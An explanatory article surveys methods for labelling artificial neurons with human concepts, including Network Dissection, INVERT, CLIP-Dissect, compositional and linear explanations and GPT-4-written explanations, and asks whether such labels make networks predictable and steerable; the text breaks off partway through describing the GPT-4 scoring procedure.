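# Labelling artificial neurons with human concepts, and whether it makes neural networks intuitive tools

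## Neurons, labels and the case for intuitive tools

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Small elements called neurons, or units, do this arithmetic, and a layer is a group of neurons at the same depth. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, determines what each neuron does by adjusting the network's weights, the multipliers on its internal connections, until the outputs are close to the ones its builders want. The builders then have a working system but no explanation of what most of its parts are for.

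Interpretability researchers try to supply that account, and one of their oldest methods is to label neurons. A researcher looks at the inputs that make a neuron respond and labels it with what they have in common, such as "face", "tree" or "legal text". The label links the neuron to a concept, meaning a property of inputs that people can name and recognise. If enough neurons had true labels, a person might be able to look inside a network and see why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether neurons allow this, and the debate intensified again in the autumn of 2026.

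### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy case with three incoming numbers, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron whose weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6 = 0.666

The nonlinear function in their example is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this neuron outputs 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum for the same inputs is −3.018, so it outputs zero. A neuron's output is called its activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is far from its resting value, which for a ReLU neuron is zero.

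This arithmetic isn't defined in terms of human concepts such as faces or trees. In the first layer of an image network, the inputs are pixels, so a person can sometimes read the weights as a small picture of an edge. In deeper layers, the inputs are the activations of other neurons and the weights mean little by themselves, so researchers usually run many inputs through the network and observe how the neurons respond. A neuron's label is a hypothesis about its behaviour and can be wrong.

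Convolutional networks were for many years the standard design for images. In these networks, a neuron applies the same small block of weights at every position in the picture and produces an activation map, with one number per position. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position within it. Labelling studies mostly treat the channel as the neuron, which suits their purpose because a dog detector should respond to a dog anywhere in the picture.

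Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Every layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector after layer *i* is

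r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

A transformer's neurons, in the sense that matters for labelling, are the hidden units of its MLPs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the MLP out as a sum over these units. Each has two vectors, both fixed once training ends: a key **k**, which holds its incoming weights, and a value **v**. Leaving out constant terms, the output for an incoming vector **x** is

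m = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x · kᵢ is the weighted sum from the toy example, f is the nonlinear function, and f(x · kᵢ) is the activation. So a neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires on text that describes a period of time and ends with "a". Its value vector raises the score of the word "while". Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, 65,536 in all, which is small by today's standards.

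A label for a neuron of this kind can describe either what makes it fire or what it adds to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, that adds "John" to the stream both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Passwords and scripture look unrelated as inputs, and an automated description of what makes the neuron fire does not mention John, the output they share.

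Many recent models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums, put one through the nonlinear function and multiply the result by the other. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and a negative activation adds the same vector with its sign reversed. Some researchers therefore treat the two signs as separate "poles" and ask what each one is for.

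Mathematics gives a reason to begin with single neurons rather than mixtures of them. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, so that each coordinate becomes a blend of the old ones, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The residual stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special standing. Activations inside the MLP do, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how a Llama model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The set was about a hundred times smaller when they used the activations inside the MLP than when they used the MLP's output, and they suspect that the special standing of the activations explains the difference. This gives some reason to expect neurons to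 be meaningful, but people may not have a word for what a given neuron means.

### Grandmothers, cats and film reviews

The idea that one cell might stand for one thing comes from neuroscience, and its best-known name, the "grandmother cell", comes from a joke. Around 1969 the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin told a class at MIT about an imaginary neurosurgeon who cured a man's obsession with his mother by removing every brain cell that responded to her, then went on to study "grandmother cells". Few people wanted to defend the theory that each object has its own cell, since the practical arguments against it seemed overwhelming. In 2005, recordings from epilepsy patients revealed cells that responded very selectively to particular celebrities. One fired for photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. The researchers took this as evidence that only a few cells respond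 to any given person, which is a weaker claim than one cell per object.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, were inspired by the grandmother cell. They trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then searched it for a neuron that could tell faces from other images. On 37,000 test images, about 35% of them faces, the best neuron was right 81.7% of the time. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%. When the researchers removed the training frames in which a face-detection program found a face and retrained the network, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the selectivity came from seeing faces. They also found a neuron for human bodies (76.7%) and one for cat faces (74.8%), and the cat neuron became famous after the work appeared at a 2012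 conference.

Despite its fame, the best cat neuron was a poor cat detector, though it was selective for cats. It made only about 28% fewer errors than answering "no" for every image. The researchers also chose the neuron and its cut-off on the same images they used to score it, which inflates the result.

A much clearer example came from text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. It was a recurrent network, an older design that processes text in order and carries a memory forward, here of 4,096 units. When they checked which units a simple classifier used to judge a review's tone, they found that it relied almost entirely on one. A cut-off on that unit's value sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy,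 compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

Radford and colleagues then held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. At +1 the network produced favourable reviews, and at −1 it produced unfavourable ones, although some samples from the negative setting still contained praise (one began "Great little item"). Le and colleagues had shown that the cat neuron's activation correlated with the presence of cats, but this experiment showed that changing a neuron changed the network's output in the direction the neuron's name suggested.

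### From names to trust

Results like the sentiment neuron invite a larger argument, which researchers more often assume than state. The five steps here are a reconstruction, and no single author has set them out in this form:

1. Many neurons respond to something people can name.
2. Researchers can find the names, and the names are faithful: they correctly predict the neuron's behaviour, including on inputs that nobody used to write them.
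3. The neuron affects the network's output as its name suggests.
4. Names of parts add up to an understanding of the whole.
5. A person with that understanding can predict the network, steer it and rightly trust it.

The published claims closest to the case for intuitive tools are in *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*. The primer claims that networks contain features people can study rigorously, that weights connect these features into circuits people can also study, and that similar features and circuits appear across models. It describes features as directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and holds that networks do not reduce to interpretable neurons. It makes no claim about what a user could do with this knowledge.

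The recent dispute has centred on whether many neurons have a nameable subject. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to examine the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, such as text about military bases or phrases that end with a time range. But they found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, and whether a neuron has a nameable subject depends greatly on whether its patterns share a theme. Observations of neurons with unrelated patterns, along with the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons, led much of the field to give up on interpreting single neurons.

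In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. An OpenAI project that Cammarata helped start in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, and Cammarata says that the newer one changes with the choice of thresholds and with what counts as "one thing". The gap between them therefore shows how much the answer depends on the way researchers ask the question, rather than how much progress they have made.

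Even perfect labels for what makes neurons fire would not show how those neurons affect the network's output. A neuron could respond to every cat and have no effect on what the network outputs about cats. Neurons also act in combination. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the word that the layer as a whole favoured was not the top word of any single neuron in it. Someone with a correct label for each neuron would still have to work out what hundreds of them do together.

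Elhage and colleagues compared understanding a neural network to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Five years later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still call such understanding an "ambitious hope" in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and they treat neurons as units that each contribute to several features depending on context. Arora and colleagues had partial success with a Llama model that had to go from a city to its state and then to the state capital. They found small sets of neurons that carry the intermediate step, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

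The larger a network is, the harder it is to follow as a whole. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The biggest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

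### What would make a network an intuitive tool

The last step can't be tested until "intuitive" is defined. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, calls the study of neurons "an intuitive way" to interpret a network. There the word means that neurons are the natural place for a researcher to start, which has little bearing on the person who has to use the system. Under a stricter and more useful definition, a network is an intuitive tool for a user who can predict what it will do and can deliberately change what it does without trial and error.

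A household fuse box is intuitive in this sense if its labels are right. Someone who has never seen the house can predict that the switch marked "kitchen" will turn off the lights in the kitchen but not in the bedroom, and be right the first time. With wrong labels, or none, the same person can still find the kitchen switch by trying them one after another, and will then have just as much control, but without any help from the labels.

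To measure foresight, researchers can show people the labels and a new input, ask what the network will do, and compare their answers with its actual output. To measure control, they can let people choose a neuron by its label and change it once, then check whether the intended effect appears and what else changes. The sentiment neuron does fairly well on both measures, but only for one property of one kind of text. Right trust can be measured by whether people rely on the network where it is correct and overrule it where it is not. The hard cases matter most here, because labels that work only on ordinary inputs would miss bad behaviour that has not yet turned up in use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies the hope of anticipating such behaviour as one of the original motives for the research.

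Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), report that steering a model's behaviour through its neurons works about as well as using methods that need training. This supports using neurons as controls, but an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, so it remains unclear whether a person with a list of labels would have known which ones to adjust.

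A tool can also become intuitive without labels. Most drivers can predict and steer a car without being able to name the parts of its engine, and people who use a language model every day develop a feel for it in much the same way. A fair test of labels therefore needs a comparison group that gets equal practice on the same network without them.

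## What it means for a neuron to detect a concept

The argument that neural networks are intuitive tools assumes that many neurons respond to something people can name. Whether they do depends on what counts as responding. Someone who says "this neuron detects dogs" could mean that it fires whenever there is a dog, that there is a dog whenever it fires, or only that it fires more strongly for dogs than for most other things. A neuron can meet one of these standards and fail the others, and researchers applying different standards have reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of network.

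### Network Dissection, step by step

The best-known attempt to define exactly what it means for a neuron to detect a concept is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which measures how closely the area of a picture where a neuron fires matches the area the concept occupies.

For this they needed pictures whose contents they already knew, so they merged several existing collections into a dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture. Most of the others apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

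The procedure for one neuron then runs as follows:

1. Run every picture through the network and collect the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the activation that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. This is its threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare that region with the pixels that belong to each concept, known as the concept's mask.
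5. Give the neuron the label of the best-matching concept, and count it as a detector if the match scores above 0.04.

The score in the last two steps is intersection over union, or IoU. If M is the neuron's region and L the concept's mask,

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over the pictures. Suppose there is only one picture, in which the neuron's region covers 200 pixels, a dog covers 300, and the two share 100. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. The score drops if the neuron misses parts of dogs, and it also drops if the neuron fires on things that aren't dogs. A perfect score of 1 would require it to outline every dog exactly and fire nowhere else.

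### What the cut-off lets through

A score of 0.25 is high for this method, and only the best detectors for things like buses and aeroplanes exceed it. The cut-off is much lower, at 0.04. With the same region and the same dog, an overlap of 20 pixels is enough to pass, since 20/480 is about 0.042. Nine tenths of the area where the neuron fires most strongly would then lie outside the dog, and the neuron would miss 280 of the dog's 300 pixels.

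That is still much better than chance, since a neuron that fired at random positions would score below 0.005 on average, whatever the concept. So a neuron that barely passes has a real statistical link with dogs, but anyone who used it to find dogs would be wrong most of the time. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so 0.04 is reasonable for comparing networks, though it is a poor guide to any single neuron.

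A neuron can match a concept well and still get a low score. The threshold limits each neuron's region to 0.5% of positions, so if a concept covers 5% of the pixels, even a neuron that fires only on that concept can't score above 0.1. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe an "airplane" neuron with an IoU of only 0.09. They used a slightly looser threshold and masks supplied by a computer-vision model. On photographs from another dataset, the neuron's peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on aeroplanes and its accuracy on everything else).

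The threshold can also change the label. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the 2017 work, describes one neuron that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. At a looser threshold, the best label for both is "brown". Both neurons respond to brown things in general but most strongly to something more specific, so a label is only accurate for a particular level of firing.

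The method also can't find a concept that Broden lacks, such as Zhou and colleagues' example of "the corner of a room". Sometimes it picks a related word instead. For example, people described one neuron as responding to windows, but the method labelled it "chequered".

### Which neurons matched which concepts

The researchers used human judgement to check their labels for neurons in AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers. The version they used was trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. Online workers wrote a short description of each neuron after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other workers judged whether the description was valid. The table shows the number of neurons whose descriptions were judged valid. Its last row gives the share of those neurons for which raters also accepted the label from Network Dissection.

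| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Neurons with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
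| Network Dissection label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Nearly all the describable neurons in the first layer respond to colours or textures, while most of those in the last respond to objects. The automatic labels also work best in the last layer, but even there they work for only 71% of 194 neurons, or about 138, which is a little over half of the layer. The raters saw only the 15 images that activated each neuron most strongly, so their approval shows that a label fits the neuron's strongest responses, but not how many dogs a "dog" neuron does not respond to.

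In 2020, Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts in VGG-16, a deeper network, again trained on places. The 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours at the 0.04 cut-off. The training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "runway", not objects such as aeroplanes or trees.

A network's task seems to determine which detectors it develops. Networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than networks trained to name objects, perhaps because recognising a scene requires noticing several objects in it. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour detectors, because its input contained no colour.

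### Neurons against random mixtures

With 1,197 concepts to choose from, almost anything might match one of them. An influential finding from 2013 was that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. If that were right, naming neurons would be arbitrary, because any other way of dividing up the layer would give equally good names.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They replaced them with 256 mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the neurons, and took the weights from a random rotation, written Q. A rotation keeps every distance between activations the same, so the mixtures hold exactly the same information. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, one can feed in the rotated activations r = Qf(x) and undo the rotation afterwards:

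g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

The new network gives the same answers as the old one, but its mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons did. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

This is good evidence that the labels aren't just a product of searching a long list, because the mixtures were compared with the same list. It also shows that neurons in this layer match nameable concepts much better than random directions do. Some carefully chosen mixture might still match "dog" better than any single neuron. And because the test counts units above a cut-off, a moderate fall in scores could produce a large fall in the count.

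The network also doesn't need this arrangement to perform well. AlexNet reached 51.9% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues retrained its later layers on unrotated activations, and 51.7% when they used rotated ones. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) similarly concludes that the choice of directions matters in a network, but that equal accuracy doesn't require one unique set.

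Neurons are probably special directions because of the nonlinear function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this with an experiment that replaced the usual function with ones that single out other directions. After training, activations clustered around those directions instead of around the neurons. The role of the nonlinear function would also explain why, in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), image networks that started from different random weights resembled each other more when compared neuron by neuron than after a random rotation.

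*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, November 2026) added the comparison missing from the 2017 test, with the best possible rotation. The researchers studied 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to the most closely correlated axis in another, then checked the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in every pair of models. The best rotation did clearly better than the models' own axes for all 12 models, including when the researchers compared the models with human brain responses and with linguistic features.

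These axes belong to the residual stream, whose coordinates have no built-in special role, so it is surprising that the models' own axes had even a small advantage. We can infer little from this result about the neurons inside an MLP. De Varda and colleagues note that vision networks come much closer to the best rotation, which suggests that labelling may not work as well in language models as it does in image networks.

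### One neuron, several scores

Researchers have also used measures other than IoU, and different measures can give conflicting results for the same neuron. One such measure is precision, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues applied to image networks in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), before Network Dissection existed. They showed online workers the 60 images that most strongly activated a neuron and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that didn't fit. The neuron's precision is the share of images that did fit. About 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%.

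Another measure compares averages. Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, is

(μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest)

where μ_A is the neuron's mean activation for one class of images and μ_rest its mean for all the others. One neuron in VGG-16 has a mean of 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for everything else, so its CCMAS is 142.4/172.8, or 0.82. Averages can mislead when a neuron is usually silent. If it fired for a single photograph of a bus and for nothing else at all, its CCMAS would be a perfect 1.

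Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared these measures on a version of AlexNet trained to name 1,000 kinds of object. They used about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. One AlexNet neuron scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw" on CCMAS, while the most common class among its strongest images was "orangutan". Their main example is a neuron that seems to detect Monarch butterflies:

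| What the measure asks | Score |
|---|---|
| Precision: what share of its 60 strongest images show Monarchs? | 0.98 |
| CCMAS: how far is its mean for Monarchs above its mean for the rest? | 0.92 |
| Informedness: at the best cut-off, what share of Monarchs pass, minus the share of other images that pass? | 0.82 |
| What share of all Monarchs are among its 60 strongest images? | 0.05 |
| What share of the images above the best cut-off are not Monarchs? | over 0.99 |

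By the first two measures, this neuron is an excellent Monarch detector. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs didn't activate it at all, and no cut-off separates Monarchs from other images well. A strict cut-off misses about 95% of the Monarchs, and a lenient one includes so many other images that they outnumber the Monarchs by more than a hundred to one. Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

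That conclusion seems too strong, because the last figure depends heavily on how rare Monarchs are. An informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of the other images can have passed the cut-off. But only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch, so even a modest share of the others would outnumber them. If half the photographs had shown Monarchs, the same neuron with the same cut-off would have been right most of the time. An informedness of 0.82 is also equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 91%, which is better than the 85.6% of the "airplane" neuron that Bau and colleagues present as a success.

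Gale and colleagues make a stronger case about the label. They suggest that the neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things. On ordinary images, a person who trusted the label "Monarch butterfly" and expected a Monarch whenever the neuron fired would nearly always be wrong. Someone trying to predict the network therefore needs information that a label alone doesn't give: how often the neuron fires when the concept is present, how often the concept is present when it fires, and which images and cut-off those figures come from.

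IoU can disagree with precision too. Gale and colleagues took neurons that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" and tested them on 100,000 photographs, 300 of which showed buses. In one network, GoogLeNet, the neuron with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) had no buses among the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly. Another neuron had a lower IoU (0.08), but 58 of its top 100 photographs showed buses. The two measures used different pictures, and a neuron that seems to detect buses in Broden's images may respond even more strongly to something that Broden doesn't contain.

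Selectivity can also arise without learning. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* found units selective for 39 of 1,000 object classes in networks with random weights. A high selectivity score is therefore weak evidence that training turned a neuron into a detector. Finding out whether the network relies on that neuron requires a separate experiment, such as switching it off.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

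It is even harder to show that a neuron responds to only one thing. The most famous example is a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues found it and other celebrity cells in epilepsy patients, and reported them in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005).

The patients had limited time to look at pictures. According to New Scientist's *Why your brain has a 'Jennifer Aniston cell'* (2005), each saw between 71 and 114 images in the screening test, and 132 of the 993 recorded cells responded to at least one. A cell that responds to Aniston but to none of 100 other pictures chosen at random could still respond to 3% of all such pictures, because a cell with that response rate would stay silent through 100 of them about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). For a person who can recognise 10,000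 people, places and things, 3% is 300. Even if the cell stayed silent through several hundred pictures, it could still respond to dozens of the 10,000.

Further testing turned up exceptions. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, and didn't respond to Aniston standing beside Brad Pitt. The cell might have represented the series, or Aniston's character in it, and a handful of photographs isn't enough to tell which. *A theory of the brain* describes other cells that responded to both the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, or to both a spider and a snake. Feucht and Bau note that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, has since come to doubt this line of work.

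Some neuroscientists now get around the shortage of pictures by testing a model of the brain instead of the brain. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trained networks to match people's brain responses, then used a version of Network Dissection to label small regions of the brain from images those people had never seen. This allows far more tests, but the quality of the labels depends on how well the networks imitate the brain.

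Researchers can test an artificial neuron directly, on as many inputs as they can collect. If a neuron responded to none of the roughly 720,000 photographs that Gale and colleagues used, the same reasoning would put its response rate below about one in 240,000. That limit applies only to photographs from the same source, not to drawings, X-rays or images designed to fool the network.

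## How labels are produced automatically

Network Dissection depends on hand-labelled pictures and a fixed list of concepts. Later methods relax one or both of these requirements. Each needs candidate labels and some evidence for choosing between them, and its typical mistakes come from either the candidates or the evidence.

### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

INVERT, a method from Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, needs to know whether a picture contains a concept, but not where. The researchers mostly used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories such as "motor vehicle". INVERT averages a neuron's activation map into one number per picture. For each concept, it then pairs every picture that contains the concept with every picture that doesn't,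 and calculates

AUC = pairs in which the picture with the concept has the higher activation / all pairs

A neuron whose activation is unrelated to the concept has an AUC of about 0.5, and a neuron that activates more strongly on every picture with the concept than on any picture without it has an AUC of 1. The concept with the highest AUC becomes the label. INVERT also runs a significance test, but this is a weak safeguard by itself because about 70 of the 1,473 concepts would pass by chance at the usual 5% level.

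Each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier stands for a class, so its correct label is known. INVERT found the right class for 73% of these neurons in one network and 87% in another, while Network Dissection found it for 19% in both. These neurons each produce a single number rather than a map, which gives Network Dissection little information. On two networks that produce maps, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

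As with the Monarch butterfly neuron, a label for a rare concept can score highly despite many false alarms. For one neuron in ResNet-18, an image network, INVERT's best three-concept label was "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. About 150 of the photographs, or 0.3%, fit that label, and a typical one ranks below about 2,000 photographs with none of these vehicles. When Bykov and colleagues required the label to cover at least 1% of the photographs, it became "public transport or motor vehicle, but not car", and the AUC fell to 0.82. INVERT's users have to choose how broad the labels should be, because narrow labels usually score highest.

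Like Network Dissection, INVERT can mislabel a neuron when the right concept is missing from its list. It labelled another ResNet-18 neuron "African chameleon". The researchers then added 50 pictures overlaid with Chinese text and 50 overlaid with Latin text, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron is one of the three most strongly connected to the network's "carton" output. The first label had hidden the network's use of Chinese text as a shortcut for recognising cartons, and the researchers found this only because they already suspected that Chinese watermarks mattered.

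Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for labelled pictures altogether. They used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which turns both pictures and text into vectors and gives matching pairs similar ones. Their method has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to score how well each picture matches each candidate word. If Iᵢ is the vector of picture i and Tⱼ the vector of word j, the score is Pᵢⱼ = Iᵢ · Tⱼ.
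2. Run the same pictures through the network under study and record the neuron's average activation for each one.
3. Choose the word whose scores best fit those activations.

The candidates were the 20,000 most common English words, and adding another word requires no new labelling. The results depend heavily on how the third step measures "best fit". With cosine similarity, a simple measure that uses all the pictures, the method found the right class for only 10% of output neurons on average. With the best measure, it found the right class for 77%. This measure uses the 100 pictures that activate the neuron most strongly, and a word scores higher if it suits all of them and lower if it would also suit many other neurons.

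CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of the network ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. It can also label a neuron with a concept that none of the pictures show. Using a set of small images without any dogs, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 output neurons for dog breeds, because CLIP can rank those images by how much they look like a given breed. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5%.

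The method does poorly where CLIP does, for example on astronomical images. It also ignores where in the picture a neuron fires, which makes edges and other local patterns harder to identify. Bykov and colleagues object that explaining one network with another adds a second system that nobody fully understands. This is a real drawback, but a person can still check a proposed label against the neuron's activations without trusting CLIP.

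### Labels made of several concepts

Many neurons don't match any single word. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection to search for logical formulas. The program scores each concept by IoU and keeps the ten best. It then joins each one to other concepts with "and", "or" or "and not", keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts. For one neuron in a network trained to recognise places, it found "(water or river) and not blue". Network Dissection had labelled another neuron "bullring", but a longer formula showed that it responds to sports grounds in general, including baseball fields and tennis courts, though not football fields. That neuron's IoU rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.17 with ten.

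Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some of this increase may come from the search itself, because a longer formula can always fit the pictures used to choose it at least as well as a shorter one. The search also skips most possible formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a search that always finds the best-scoring formula.

Formulas can be harder to understand than words. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. In about a third of the meaningful cases, a person had to work out what the concepts had in common. For example, the pictures for "cradle or bus or fire escape" show vertical rails, which the dataset has no label for.

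In the same study, easily labelled neurons were not a reliable sign of a good network. The image network was more accurate on inputs that activated such neurons (a correlation of 0.31), but a network trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another was less accurate on such inputs (−0.60). This network's easily labelled neurons had learned shortcuts. One favoured "contradiction" when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second didn't.

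Logical formulas treat a neuron as either on or off. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, instead describe its activation as a weighted sum:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

where P is the probability that the picture contains the concept. These probabilities come either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP. The program first fits weights to all the candidate concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another one no longer improves the prediction enough. It uses 70% of the pictures for fitting and keeps 20% for the final test.

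They fitted the whole range of activations because of what they found when they switched off ResNet-50's neurons one at a time. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly, out of 50,000, accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on the network's predictions. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%. A strong activation matters more than a weak one, but there are so many weaker ones that a label based on the top images leaves out most of what the neuron does. For example, ResNet-50's neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs, but the older methods found only the snow.

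On new pictures, the predictions from these weighted sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations in ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. Even the best method therefore accounted for only about 14% of the variation in activations (the square of 0.38). Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this damaged the network's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average, the weighted sums scored 0.07.

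### Explanations written by a language model

All these methods choose from a list, which works less well for language models, whose neurons may respond to something like "the second half of a comparison". Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write the labels itself. Their subject was GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure:

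1. Run 60,000 passages of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record each neuron's activation at every token.
2. For one neuron, take the five passages that contain its highest activations.
3. Show GPT-4 each token in these passages next to its activation, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give a second copy of GPT-4 the explanation and some new passages, without the activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
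5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the explanation's score.

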